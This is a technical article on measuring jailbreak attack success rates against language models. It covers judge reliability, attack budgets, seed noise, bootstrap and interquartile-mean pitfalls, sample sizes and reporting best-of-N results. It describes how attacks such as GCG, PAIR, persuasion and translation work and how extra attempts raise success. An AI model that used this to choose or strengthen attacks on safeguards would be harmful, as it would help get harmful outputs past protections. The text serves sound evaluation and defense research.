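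He and colleagues repeated their tests with a different attacker model. Best-of-N doesn't use an attacker model, yet its success rates on HarmBench's 200 behaviors differ between the two sets of results by 0.5 to 6.5 points, depending on the target. Best-of-N may have been rerun by accident, and if so, these differences show roughly how much the seed can change a success rate. Raising the budget from one call to 100 had a far larger effect, increasing Best-of-N's average success rate on JailbreakBench from 9% to 79%.

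Using the same attacker model against the open model gpt-oss-120b, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 47 of JailbreakBench's 100 behaviors but none of HarmBench's 200. The zero looks like the result of a bug or of a single failed run shared by all 200 behaviors. The attack's description suggests that it uses one collection of strategies for every behavior, so a poor collection could make it fail on all of them.

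Two attacks that make the same number of target calls can still use different amounts of resources, because they also call an attacker model. To reach a 60% success rate on Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM needed one target call and an average of 17 attacker calls, while PAIR needed 13 target calls and 7 attacker calls. ReNeLLM is more efficient if the target's provider bans suspicious accounts, but PAIR may be more efficient if target calls are plentiful. Replacing the attacker model with another of similar size raised AutoDAN's average success rate on HarmBench from 27.7% to 49.0%, although the other six attacks that use an attacker model changed by about five points or less.

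Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the search setup. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of 50 behaviors, and DeepInception succeeded on 32%. They then cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one and gave DeepInception five responses instead of one. The rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16%, and DeepInception's rose to 66%. On 50 behaviors, two runs with different seeds could differ by up to about 20 points, so these changes of 48 and 34 points are well beyond seed noise. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the budget, because a single search also explores fewer starting points than five.

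### Two conditions for comparing success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat each ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability of success. They argue that two ASRs can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions, conceptual coherence and measurement validity.

Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying quantities are worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the standard treatment would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. Comparing the best of 392 responses with a single response fails for the same reason.

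Measurement validity means that each ASR accurately estimates the quantity it is meant to measure. A test set can undermine validity if its requests aren't harmful. In the set of 160 requests, models complied with 31% to 52% without any jailbreak. Some requests asked for information that no provider forbids, such as tips for using adult dating apps. The evaluation that introduced the set reported especially high success rates for political requests and presented this as a failure of OpenAI's ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten political requests and judged that answering would clearly break the policy for only one of them. They judged seven to be borderline and two to be clearly allowed.

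### The judge

The other main threat to validity is the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 behaviors each, and judged the responses in three ways. The first, keyword matching, only checks for refusal phrases. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of responses. The third is a language model, Qwen3-30B, that uses StrongREJECT's rubric to score whether the response refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The table shows three of the attacks. The persuasion attack rewrites the request as an argument for complying.

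| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attacks ranked first by keyword matching and last by the rubric. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these responses as successes because they contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help anyone commit a crime.

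The judges also can't be ordered from lenient to strict. The classifier gave the translation attacks a much higher score than the rubric judge did, but found no successes for DeepInception. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate the rubric judge against human labels, so 2.7% may not be the correct figure. The procedures also differed in how they chose among several responses to the same request. Even so, which attack looks most dangerous depends on which column of the table a reader sees.

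Beyer and colleagues found similar inconsistencies at a much larger scale when they applied two popular automated judges, from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, to about 5.3 million responses from ten attacks on 25 models. The StrongREJECT judge consistently counted fewer successes, as expected from its stricter definition. The gap between the judges varied, reaching 25 points for some attacks and 24 for some models, so the choice of judge can change how attacks and models rank.

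Beyer and colleagues also reexamined a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT's 313 requests. An automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses safe and 78.9% of Claude's, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.004). Human labelers rated 92% of o1's responses safe and 90% of Claude's, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). The automated judge had underestimated the safety of both models, but Claude's by more than twice as much. Some of these numbers are approximate because Beyer and colleagues read them off a chart. They also note that larger internal tests supported the original paper's broader conclusions.

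Writing style can also change a judge's verdict. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 responses from JailbreakBench, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each in the style of a bulleted list, a news report or a story. People who labeled the new versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. HarmBench's judge missed 12% of the harmful responses in their original form and 36% when they were written as stories. The share rose from 50% to 70% for another judge, ShieldGemma, and hardly changed for Llama Guard. These percentages come from only 50 harmful responses, so the increase for HarmBench's judge is 12 additional misses.

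The storytelling style also made HarmBench's judge less likely to flag harmless responses. In total, it flagged 55 of the original responses and 39 of the stories, although each set contained 50 harmful responses. An attack that produces stories could therefore appear 16 points weaker than an equally successful attack that produces plain answers. The classifier's score of zero for DeepInception may reflect a similar problem, although Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this.

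*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels for the output of five attack methods on four open models. On a balanced selection of responses, the judges' accuracy was often close to chance. HarmBench's judge, for example, was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to repeated plain requests and on 58% of Gemma-27B's.

Changing the cutoff for a "harmful" verdict wouldn't have solved the problem. The researchers calculated how often JailJudge, another of the four judges, gives a random harmful response a higher score than a random harmless one. This rate would be 100% for a perfect judge and 50% for random guessing. On Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's rate was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack. Combining the judges didn't help much either, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

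These results apply to difficult cases, because Schwinn and colleagues saved effort by asking people to label only responses that StrongREJECT's automated judge had already flagged as harmful. That excluded most of the plain refusals, which almost any judge gets right. A judge can match 90% of human labels on an ordinary mix of responses, as JailbreakBench's did, and still be near chance on this set. But flagged responses determine an ASR. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 as harmful, or 22%, though its text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups. The 22% depends heavily on which attacks produced the responses, so it isn't a general error rate for the StrongREJECT judge.

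### How judge errors accumulate

A judge's false positives inflate the success rate more when an attack gets many tries. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false success in K harmless responses is 1 − (1 − f)^K. The next table shows the share of behaviors that would count as broken even if the target model never gave a harmful answer.

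| Error rate per response | 1 response | 10 responses | 50 responses | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

A judge that correctly labels 98% of harmless responses would record a false success on 64% of behaviors if an attack sampled 50 harmless responses for each. The same judge's errors would add at most two percentage points to the success rate of an attack that samples one response per behavior.

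Real errors probably accumulate more slowly than this. A judge that misreads one response is likely to misread similar responses to the same request, so its errors cluster on a few behaviors. Plain refusals are also easy to recognize. In He and colleagues' tests against GPT-4o, Best-of-N failed on 45.5% of HarmBench behaviors, so Llama Guard 4 judged all 100 responses to each of those behaviors harmless. If it had made independent errors on 2% of harmless responses, Best-of-N would have failed on no more than 13% of behaviors. Its error rate on harmless responses must therefore have been lower, or its errors must have been strongly clustered.

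The risk is greater when the target produces incoherent or half-relevant text. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of their 50 requests 100 times without changing the wording. Every request had at least one success by keyword matching. The rate was 80% by the classifier, 50% by the rubric judge, and about 42% by one researcher's informal reading. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

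Schwinn and colleagues tried to correct for false positives by multiplying each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also rated as harmful. In the case they highlight, Best-of-N went from the highest success rate to the lowest. The correction makes sense for an attack that stops at its first flagged response, but it lowers the ASR too much when a behavior has several, because a later one may be harmful even if the first is not. It also ignores harmful responses the judge didn't flag.

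Some attacks use a judge's scores to guide the search. GCG-REINFORCE, one of the five methods in the study, looks for suffixes that elicit responses the judge rates as harmful, so it can also find suffixes that elicit responses the judge wrongly rates as harmful. In the attacks that Schwinn and colleagues followed step by step, human ratings of harmfulness stayed mostly flat as the search went on.

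### Why more seeds don't help

Averaging over more runs reduces an estimate's variance but not a constant bias. The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. Suppose a judge adds 10 points to an ASR and the search noise has a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The typical error is √(10² + 2.7²), or 10.4 points, with one run and 10.0 points with ten. Even a judge with perfectly consistent verdicts can have this bias, so it is a separate problem from the random verdicts that Monteuuis and colleagues studied by raising the judge's temperature.

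Running more seeds doesn't remove differences caused by code or budget, because every run uses the same code and budget. An ASR of 63% from GCG code with the whitespace bug may accurately measure that code, and ten more runs would confirm it, but it doesn't measure GCG itself or the target model's safety.

In reply to these criticisms, Beyer and colleagues themselves argue that a large enough effect shows up even in a small or flawed test. One well-known study showed with only 50 behaviors that attacks tailored to a particular model can reach very high success rates. Beyer and colleagues also point out that image recognition and image generation advanced quickly despite imperfect benchmarks.

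The formula for the expected ASR shows how large a gap between two systems must be before judge errors can't reverse their order. Suppose each behavior gets one response, and the judge's true and false positive rates each differ by at most d between the systems. If the systems are equally safe, those differences can create a gap of at most d between their expected ASRs. A larger gap must have the right sign, as long as the judge is better than guessing. In tests by Eiras and colleagues, style alone changed one judge's miss rate by 24 points. A 50-point gap would probably keep the right sign under such a shift, but a 10-point gap might not. This bound doesn't hold when each behavior gets many responses. For example, false positive rates of 1% and 2% per response differ by only one point, but over 50 harmless responses they give a 39% and 64% chance of recording a false success.

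ReNeLLM had a large lead in the tests by He and colleagues. It ranked first at every budget in the table, and its average at 100 calls was at least 98.7% with either set of behaviors and either attacker model. But when the researchers tested newer models, with a limit of 20 calls and GPT-4o as the judge, ReNeLLM succeeded on 31% of behaviors against GPT-5 and TAP on 50%. The target, budget and judge all changed together, so it isn't clear which of them removed ReNeLLM's lead. The translation attacks' 96% was also a large effect, and nearly all of it disappeared when only the judging procedure changed.

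## Which statistical tools from reinforcement learning carry over?

Once a test has a sound judge and matched budgets, statistics can show how much uncertainty remains. Agarwal and colleagues assembled tools for this in reinforcement learning, where a typical study has a few dozen tasks, three to ten runs per task and scores with no natural limit. A typical jailbreak test has 100 or more behaviors, one run per behavior and two possible outcomes. Because of these differences, some tools give no more information than a plain success rate, and others measure something different.

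### The stratified bootstrap

A bootstrap treats the observed data as a stand-in for the population. It draws a new dataset from the old one with replacement, so some values appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the statistic. After many repeats, the middle 95% of the recalculated values gives a 95% confidence interval. The stratified version that Agarwal and colleagues recommend resamples runs separately within each task, so every new dataset keeps the same tasks and number of runs per task.

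A bootstrap interval needs fewer runs per task when it combines results from many tasks. An interval for the average score on one Atari game needed at least 20 to 30 runs before it contained the true value close to 95% of the time. An interval for the combined score across all 26 games needed only five to ten runs per game. With three runs per game, even the combined intervals were too narrow.

The procedure can also estimate how much the ASR of a per-behavior attack would change if someone reran the attack on the same list, provided there are several runs per behavior. With S runs per behavior, the bootstrap variance of the ASR is on average only (S − 1)/S of the true variance, because the runs lie closer to their own average than to the true one. This makes the standard error about 29% too small with two runs, 18% with three and 5% with ten. Multiplying it by √(S/(S − 1)) corrects this.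 For the genetic search on Vicuna, with three runs on each of 100 behaviors, the uncorrected bootstrap would give search noise of about 1.3 points instead of 1.6.

With one run per behavior, the factor (S − 1)/S is zero. Resampling a single value always returns that value, so every resampled dataset is identical to the original and the interval has zero width. A researcher who used the standard reinforcement learning software on such data would report an ASR of 74% with an interval from 74% to 74%.

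When a study has only one or two runs per task, Agarwal and colleagues suggest resampling the tasks instead. This estimates how the score would change with a different set of tasks, rather than with new runs on the same tasks, and it gave much wider intervals on the full-length Atari benchmark. In a jailbreak test, the equivalent is to resample behaviors, keeping all the runs on each behavior together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions, keeping each question's paraphrases together because they aren't independent. Each behavior's result already includes random variation from the search, so also resampling the runs within each behavior counts much of that variation twice.

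For a plain ASR with one run per behavior, bootstrapping by resampling behaviors takes more computation than the binomial formula but reproduces the same standard error, including a value of zero when the ASR is 0% or 100%. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for language-model tests unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. It is more useful for quantities whose standard error has no simple formula, such as the median number of queries an attack needs.

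The stratified bootstrap can badly understate the uncertainty in a shared-run result. Suppose a researcher finds five universal suffixes and tests each on the same 100 behaviors. Resampling within each behavior would combine one suffix's result on the first behavior with another suffix's result on the second, so strong and weak suffixes would average out within every resampled dataset. If the suffixes' true success rates average 74% with a standard deviation of 10 points, this bootstrap would give a standard error of at most 2.0 points, when the real one is at least 4.5. The researcher should keep each suffix's results together. With only five suffixes, the simplest choice is a t-interval on their five success rates, the average plus or minus 2.78 standard errors.

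### The interquartile mean

In reinforcement learning, a few tasks can dominate an average. Two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level on one Atari game, James Bond, which inflated their averages over 55 games. The median avoids that problem but ignores most of the data, so an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median. The interquartile mean (IQM) is a compromise that pools the runs from all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. It also has little bias. For SPR, one of the Atari 100k algorithms, the expected IQM with three runs differed from its 100-run value by 0.006 points, compared with 0.05 for the median.

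Success-or-failure data can't contain an outlier like the James Bond score, so trimming only distorts it. If the pooled results are sorted with failures first, removing the lowest quarter takes out failures and removing the highest quarter takes out successes. Of the half that remains, the successes make up p − 0.25 of the original data, so for a pooled success rate p,

IQM = (p − 0.25)/0.5,

cut off at 0 and 1. An ASR of 74% becomes 98%, and an ASR of 20% becomes 0. Attacks that succeed 76% and 99% of the time both get 100%. Between 25% and 75%, the formula doubles every difference between attacks but also doubles the standard error, so it makes no real difference easier to detect.

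A tester with many runs per behavior could take the interquartile mean (IQM) of the per-behavior success rates, but this drops the easiest and hardest quarters of the behaviors. If an attack always breaks 20 behaviors out of 100 and never breaks the rest, the IQM is zero, even though the model's developer needs to fix those 20. The hardest quarter matters too, because it shows whether a new attack can break behaviors that older ones couldn't.

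The IQM is more useful for measuring how many queries an attack needs to succeed. This number can range from one to many thousands, so a few long searches dominate the ordinary mean, and the number is unknown for searches that never succeed. Suppose six of eight searches succeed, after 1, 10, 10, 100, 100 and 1,000 queries, and two fail. Ranking the failures last and keeping the middle four results leaves 10, 100, 100 and 1,000, whose geometric mean is 100 queries. This method works as long as no more than a quarter of the searches fail, because the IQM drops the highest quarter of results.

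The case for using the interquartile mean (IQM) is weaker for graded harm scores, such as those from StrongREJECT's rubric. The IQM can describe a typical response, but it drops the most harmful ones. A paper that uses it should also report the share of responses that score above a high threshold.

### From performance profiles to budget curves

A performance profile shows the whole distribution of scores. For M tasks with N runs each, its height at a threshold s is the share of runs that score above s:

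F(s) = (1/MN) × (number of runs with a score above s).

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the performance profile, a curve showing the fraction of runs that score above each threshold. They prefer it to a single average, which can hide large differences between tasks. With M tasks and N runs per task, one extreme run changes the curve's height by at most 1/MN. If one algorithm's curve is higher at every threshold, that algorithm is better by any reasonable summary, but curves from large benchmarks often cross.

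With success-or-failure scores, the profile is a flat line at the ASR. It becomes informative when the score is the number of tries an attack needs to break a behavior, counted as infinite if the attack never succeeds. The curve's height at b tries is then the share of behaviors broken within b tries. The success rates that He and colleagues reported at 1, 5, 10, 30 and 100 target calls are five points on such a curve. This is close to the original use of performance profiles in research on optimization software, where they were cumulative curves.

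Beyer and colleagues ask researchers to compare attacks at the same budget or at the same success rate. A plot of success rate against budget allows both, since a vertical line through two attacks' curves shows their success rates at a given budget, and a horizontal line shows the budget each needs to reach a given success rate. To draw the curves, the tester must record when each attack first succeeds on each behavior. For GCG, this requires submitting intermediate suffixes as well as the final one, which gives the judge more chances to record a false success.

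Ehghaghi and colleagues plot a risk-compute curve, which shows an attack's success rate against the average computation used per behavior instead of the number of queries. They estimate that one forward pass through a model takes 2 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, and add up the passes made by the target, the attacker model and the judge. One GCG step tests 128 candidate suffixes and calculates a gradient, so its search alone takes about as much computation as 131 forward passes. A step of the template attack needs only one response from the target and one verdict from the judge. Computation for each behavior is counted only until the attack succeeds, so searches that keep failing use more than the average.

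Compute-to-50%-risk summarizes each curve as the average computation at which the attack first succeeds on half the behaviors. The table gives this figure in trillions of operations for two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, with the final success rate after ten steps in brackets.

| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 (99%) | 399.7 (73%) |
| PAIR | 15.5 (99%) | 38.9 (97%) |
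| Template attack | 8.2 (99%) | 22.8 (94%) |

GCG needs about 20 times as much compute on the larger model, while the template attack needs less than three times as much. The final success rates alone would have shown only that GCG became less effective. Some of the increase is due to model size alone, because a forward pass through a larger model takes more compute even if the model is no harder to break. The absolute figures are also hard to reconcile with the paper's formula for compute, which implies roughly 200 trillion operations for a single GCG step on an 8-billion-parameter model. GCG reportedly reached 50% risk on one such model after 59 trillion. The comparisons between attacks are probably more reliable than the totals.

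When Ehghaghi and colleagues ran PAIR against Qwen3-4B and its safety-trained version, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, the two models' curves crossed. The original model was harder to break at low budgets but easier at high ones. After ten steps, PAIR had succeeded on 98% of behaviors with the original and 75% with the safety-trained version. Someone who stopped the test after one or two steps could have concluded that safety training made the model easier to break.

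Compute-to-50%-risk is infinite for any run that never breaks half the behaviors, and one such run makes the average over seeds infinite. GCG breaks 52% of behaviors on average against Tulu3-DPO, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, so roughly a quarter of runs would end below 50%. Leaving those runs out would understate the compute needed to attack the model. The median over runs avoids both problems if fewer than half of the runs end below 50%.

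The paper's other summary, average efficiency, is meant to show how much risk an attacker gains per unit of computation. The published formula divides the area under the curve by the total computation, which gives an average risk, but the paper reports the results in units of risk per operation. The curves themselves are therefore a safer guide when they are available.

A budget curve needs an interval too. For a per-behavior attack, the tester can calculate an interval at each budget, or resample whole behaviors and redraw the curve each time. The points on a curve aren't independent, because a behavior that breaks within ten tries also counts as broken within 100. So a lead at five budgets is much weaker evidence than a lead in five separate tests.

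### Probability of improvement, optimality gap and ranks

Agarwal and colleagues base their Procgen percentages on the probability of improvement. To calculate it, they compare every run of the first method with every run of the second on each task, counting a win for the first as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0. They average these values within each task and then across tasks.

Ties are rare among Atari scores but common in jailbreak results, where both attacks often break the same behavior or both fail. Suppose attacks A and B succeed on a behavior with probabilities p_A and p_B. The chance that only A succeeds is p_A(1 − p_B), and the chance of a tie is p_A p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B). Adding half the ties to the wins and averaging over behaviors gives

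P(A beats B) = ½ + (ASR_A − ASR_B)/2.

For success-or-failure data, the probability of improvement is the difference in ASR on another scale. If one attack succeeds 74% of the time and another 54%, the first has a 60% probability of improvement over the second. Some researchers use 75% as the threshold for a meaningful improvement, which would require a 50-point gap in ASR.

The tester would learn more from counting how many behaviors only A broke, only B broke, both broke and neither broke. If A alone breaks 30 behaviors out of 100 and B alone breaks 10, the probability of improvement is 60%, but A wins 75% of the cases in which the attacks differ. The probability of improvement becomes more useful if the tester compares query counts instead of only success or failure. The attack that breaks a behavior with fewer queries wins, any success beats a failure, and two failures tie. This ranking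 can separate two attacks that both eventually break nearly every behavior.

The optimality gap measures how far a method falls short of a target score γ. Each run contributes γ minus its score if the score is below γ and zero otherwise, so very high scores on some runs can't offset low scores on others. With γ set to 1 and success-or-failure data, the gap is 1 − ASR. A defense paper could reverse the measure by choosing a tolerable ASR and averaging the amount by which the ASR for each type of harm exceeds it.

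Two defenses tested on ten equally large categories of harm can both have an overall ASR of 10%, even if one has a 10% ASR in every category and the other has 0% in nine categories and 100% in the tenth. With a tolerance of 10%, the average excess is zero for the first and nine percentage points for the second. Categories do differ in practice, as the template attack's compute-to-50%-risk on Qwen3-4B-SafeRL varied about fivefold between them, and cybercrime took much less compute to elicit than harassment. Measuring average excess requires plenty of data in each category, because some estimates will exceed the tolerance by chance even when no true rate does.

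A rank distribution shows how often each method comes first, second and so on when the data are resampled. Agarwal and colleagues rank the methods on each task and average the results across tasks. On a single behavior, most attacks would tie, and software that breaks ties by the attacks' order in a file would create a false ranking. A tester can instead resample the behaviors, compare every attack's overall ASR on the same resampled list, and split tied ranks equally. If two attacks break 54 and 50 of 100 behaviors and their successes are unrelated, the stronger attack would come first in only about 70% of resamples.

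### How many behaviors does a comparison need?

Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Colas and colleagues used power analysis to choose the number of seeds for each reinforcement learning algorithm. For per-behavior attacks with one run per behavior, the same reasoning gives the number of behaviors. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, an unpaired comparison needs about

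n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

behaviors per arm, where an arm is one of the attacks or defenses under comparison. The two z values come from the normal distribution. For a 5% significance level and 80% power they are 1.96 and 0.84, so the first factor is 7.85.

| True success rates | Gap (points) | Behaviors needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 20 | 91 |
| 50% and 60% | 10 | 385 |
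| 50% and 55% | 5 | 1,562 |
| 10% and 5% | 5 | 432 |
| 3% and 2% | 1 | 3,823 |

With 100 behaviors per arm, an evaluator can reliably detect a gap of about 20 points near a 50% success rate. With 40, the smallest test that Beyer and colleagues found, the gap has to be about 31 points. Detecting a 10-point improvement requires nearly all of HarmBench's 400 text behaviors. The last row is close to Alotaibi and Ahmed's comparison of their best single safeguard with the full stack of seven, which used 100 behaviors. The normal approximation is rough at such low success rates, but 100 behaviors is still clearly too few.

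Repeated runs also reduce the smallest detectable gap, but often only slightly. If two attacks both succeed about 74% of the time and have a run-to-run correlation of 0.62, the smallest gap we can reliably detect with 100 behaviors is about 17 points with one run each and 14 points with unlimited runs. Repeats help more in an example from Miller, which has 198 questions and large random variation in the answers. Raising the number of answers per question from one to ten in that example cuts the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

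For a shared-run result, the sample size is the number of runs, as in reinforcement learning. If the success rates of each method's universal suffixes have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, detecting a 10-point difference between two methods takes about 17 suffixes from each, even if every suffix is tested on unlimited behaviors. Welch's t-test, which Colas and colleagues recommend for algorithms with unequal variances, suits this comparison. It divides the difference between the two average success rates by √(s₁²/N₁ + s₂²/N₂), where s is the standard deviation of success rates across a method's suffixes and N is the number of suffixes.

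Researchers who test many models and attacks also need to account for multiple comparisons. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 64%. Colas and colleagues describe the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons, this nearly doubles the number of behaviors needed for each comparison.

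Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests altogether, because readers often take a non-significant result as proof of no difference. They prefer to report an interval for the size of the difference. Readers can see from an interval of −4 to +24 points that the test was too small, but they can't see that from the word "non-significant". Power analysis is still useful with intervals, since researchers can use it to estimate how wide the interval will be before they run the experiment.

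### Intervals for small tests and rare successes

Research on language-model evaluation offers tools that fit jailbreak data more directly. The Wilson interval for an observed success rate p on n behaviors is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. It is especially helpful for defense papers, which often report no successful attacks. With no successes on 100 behaviors, the interval runs from 0 to 3.7%, and with none on 40 it reaches 8.8%. The Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method, guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

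The Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend starts by assuming that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After s successes in n tries, the interval is the middle 95% of the updated distribution, Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s). In their simulations, this interval and the Wilson interval performed well on small samples, while the bootstrap did about as badly as the simple formula.

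The Bayesian method extends easily to comparisons. A program draws many values from each arm's distribution and subtracts one set from the other. Suppose an attack breaks 5 of 50 behaviors on an undefended model and none of 50 on a defended one. The Bayesian method then gives a 98.7% probability that the defense lowered the true rate. Fisher's exact test, a standard alternative, gives p = 0.056 for the same data, which many readers would dismiss as insignificant. Bowyer and colleagues regard Fisher's test as too conservative for small samples. But the Bayesian figure depends on its starting assumption, and neither calculation accounts for variation between training runs of the defense.

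### Clustered and paired errors

To allow for related groups, such as near-duplicate requests or translations of the same request, a clustered standard error adds the products of the deviations within each group to the ordinary variance:

SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (x_i − x̄)(x_j − x̄),

where x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, x̄ is the average, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different results in the same group. If 100 behaviors form 25 groups of four, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is about 1.6 times the ordinary one. On a mathematics test that asks each question in ten languages, Miller found a ratio of 1.88.

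Repeated runs on one behavior are also a group. Averaging each behavior's runs and calculating the standard error from those averages has the same effect as clustering. But in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors were still too small when there was little data, and only a Bayesian model of the groups gave intervals with the right coverage.

A paired analysis is useful when two attacks or defenses face the same behaviors. It calculates the difference in results on each behavior and then the standard error of those differences:

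SE² (paired) = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × correlation × SE_A × SE_B.

When both arms find the same behaviors easy or hard, the correlation is positive and the standard error shrinks without additional testing. Pairing removes variation due to behaviors, but it can't remove random variation from a single training run or universal suffix, because that variation affects only one arm.

*evalci* (2026) introduces a Python library for comparisons paired by question and clustered by repeated answer, and notes that every routine in it is decades old. Many evaluations still don't use these methods. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Messing (2026) found that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

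### Official guidance and hierarchical models

Government institutes have begun to publish statistical advice, mainly for ordinary benchmarks. NIST, the US standards agency, opened a draft for comment in early 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond a benchmark's scope. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes safeguard testing and red-teaming, even where they can be automated.

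NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) gives the more technical guidance. Like Wang, it separates claims about the benchmark's own questions, measured by benchmark accuracy, from claims about similar questions, measured by generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, calculated across questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore show a statistically significant difference in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

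NIST also recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, a kind of hierarchical model that estimates several sources of variation together. For a jailbreak test, a simple version is

log[p/(1 − p)] = μ + a_d + b_i,

where p is the chance of success, μ sets the overall level, a_d is the effect of defense d, and b_i is the difficulty of behavior i, which the model assumes follows a bell curve. By estimating how much the b_i vary, the model combines information across behaviors instead of treating each separately. In NIST's tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, mixed models often gave narrower intervals than simple averages.

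Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted a model of this type to their jailbreak results, with terms for defenses, behaviors and repeated runs. They wanted to know whether safeguards failed together because their mechanisms were similar or because some behaviors are easy to elicit whatever the defense. Controlling for how hard each behavior was to elicit from the undefended model removed 71% of the association between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard classifier. Separate success rates for each safeguard couldn't have shown this.

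The narrower intervals depend on the model's assumptions. Jailbreak results often include many behaviors that every run breaks and many that no run breaks. For these behaviors, the data show only that the difficulty is very low or very high, and the estimate of how low or high depends on the assumed bell curve. A tester can check the model by simulating data from it and comparing the numbers of always-broken and never-broken behaviors with those in the real results.

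For universal suffixes or trained defenses, the model needs another term, u_s, for the effect of run s on every behavior. Its standard deviation corresponds to τ, but on the log-odds scale. The model can distinguish a lucky suffix from an easy set of behaviors only when there are several runs, because in a single run μ and u_s always appear as the same sum.

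## Should an evaluator report the average run or the attacker's best run?

Most of the statistics borrowed from reinforcement learning describe a typical run, but an attacker who wants a single harmful answer can run a search five times, ignore four failures and use the one that succeeds. The usual rule against reporting only the best run therefore needs some care when applied to attacks.

The best of several runs beats the average by chance alone. If a method's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected maximum is about 12 points above the mean for five runs, 19 for 20 runs, and 25 for 100 runs. A paper that compares its own best of five runs with a rival's average can therefore gain about 12 points, much as the CURL paper gained from reporting its highest Atari scores. Comparing each method's best run is also unfair, because it favors erratic methods.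 A method that averages 60 with a standard deviation of 10 has an expected best of five of about 72, which beats the 67 expected from a method that averages 65 with a standard deviation of 2.

An evaluator can legitimately report the best of several runs if the attack's stated budget includes all of them. Taking the best of five runs is itself an attack, with five times the budget of a single run and its own average success rate, so it is an error to report its result as that of a single run.

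Which number to report depends on what the evaluator wants to know. To compare two attacks, the evaluator should use their average success rates over several runs at the same budget. To describe how exposed a model is, the evaluator should report the share of harmful behaviors that an attacker can elicit within N attempts. An evaluator who claims that a defense holds must report the result of the strongest known attack against it at a stated budget.

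### What an attacker gains from extra runs

Repeating a per-behavior attack helps the attacker more than the best run's overall success rate suggests, because a different run can succeed on each behavior. The genetic search that Alotaibi and Ahmed ran on Vicuna broke 74% of behaviors per run, with a run-to-run correlation of 0.62. The better of two such runs would average about 75.5%. An attacker who keeps any success from either run does much better. If m is the average success rate and p is the chance that one run breaks a given behavior, the expected share broken by at least one of two runs is

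2m − E[p²] = 1.48 − 0.667 = 0.81.

The second run therefore adds about 7 points, although the overall success rates of the two runs differ by only a few points.

An attacker may want to choose one universal suffix and use it everywhere. The evaluator should choose the suffix on one set of behaviors and measure its success rate on another, because the highest score on the first set can be partly luck. Suppose five suffixes all have a true success rate of 50%, and the evaluator tests each on 50 behaviors. If the results are independent, the best suffix will appear to succeed about 58% of the time on average, but it will average 50% on new behaviors.

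### Success within N attempts

For a whole set of behaviors, the success rate within N independent attempts is the average of each behavior's own chance of at least one success:

ASR@N = 1 − E[(1 − p)^N].

Here p is the chance that one attempt, either a single prompt or a complete search, breaks a given behavior. Because (1 − p)^N is convex in p, differences in p between behaviors make the average chance that all N attempts fail larger than the average p would suggest.

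The table shows the size of this effect by comparing two sets of behaviors with the same 5% average chance of success per attempt. In one set, every behavior has a 5% chance. In the other, p varies across behaviors and follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its parameters are α = 0.2 and β = 3.8, which give a mean of α/(α + β) = 0.05.

| Attempts | All behaviors alike | Beta(0.2, 3.8) |
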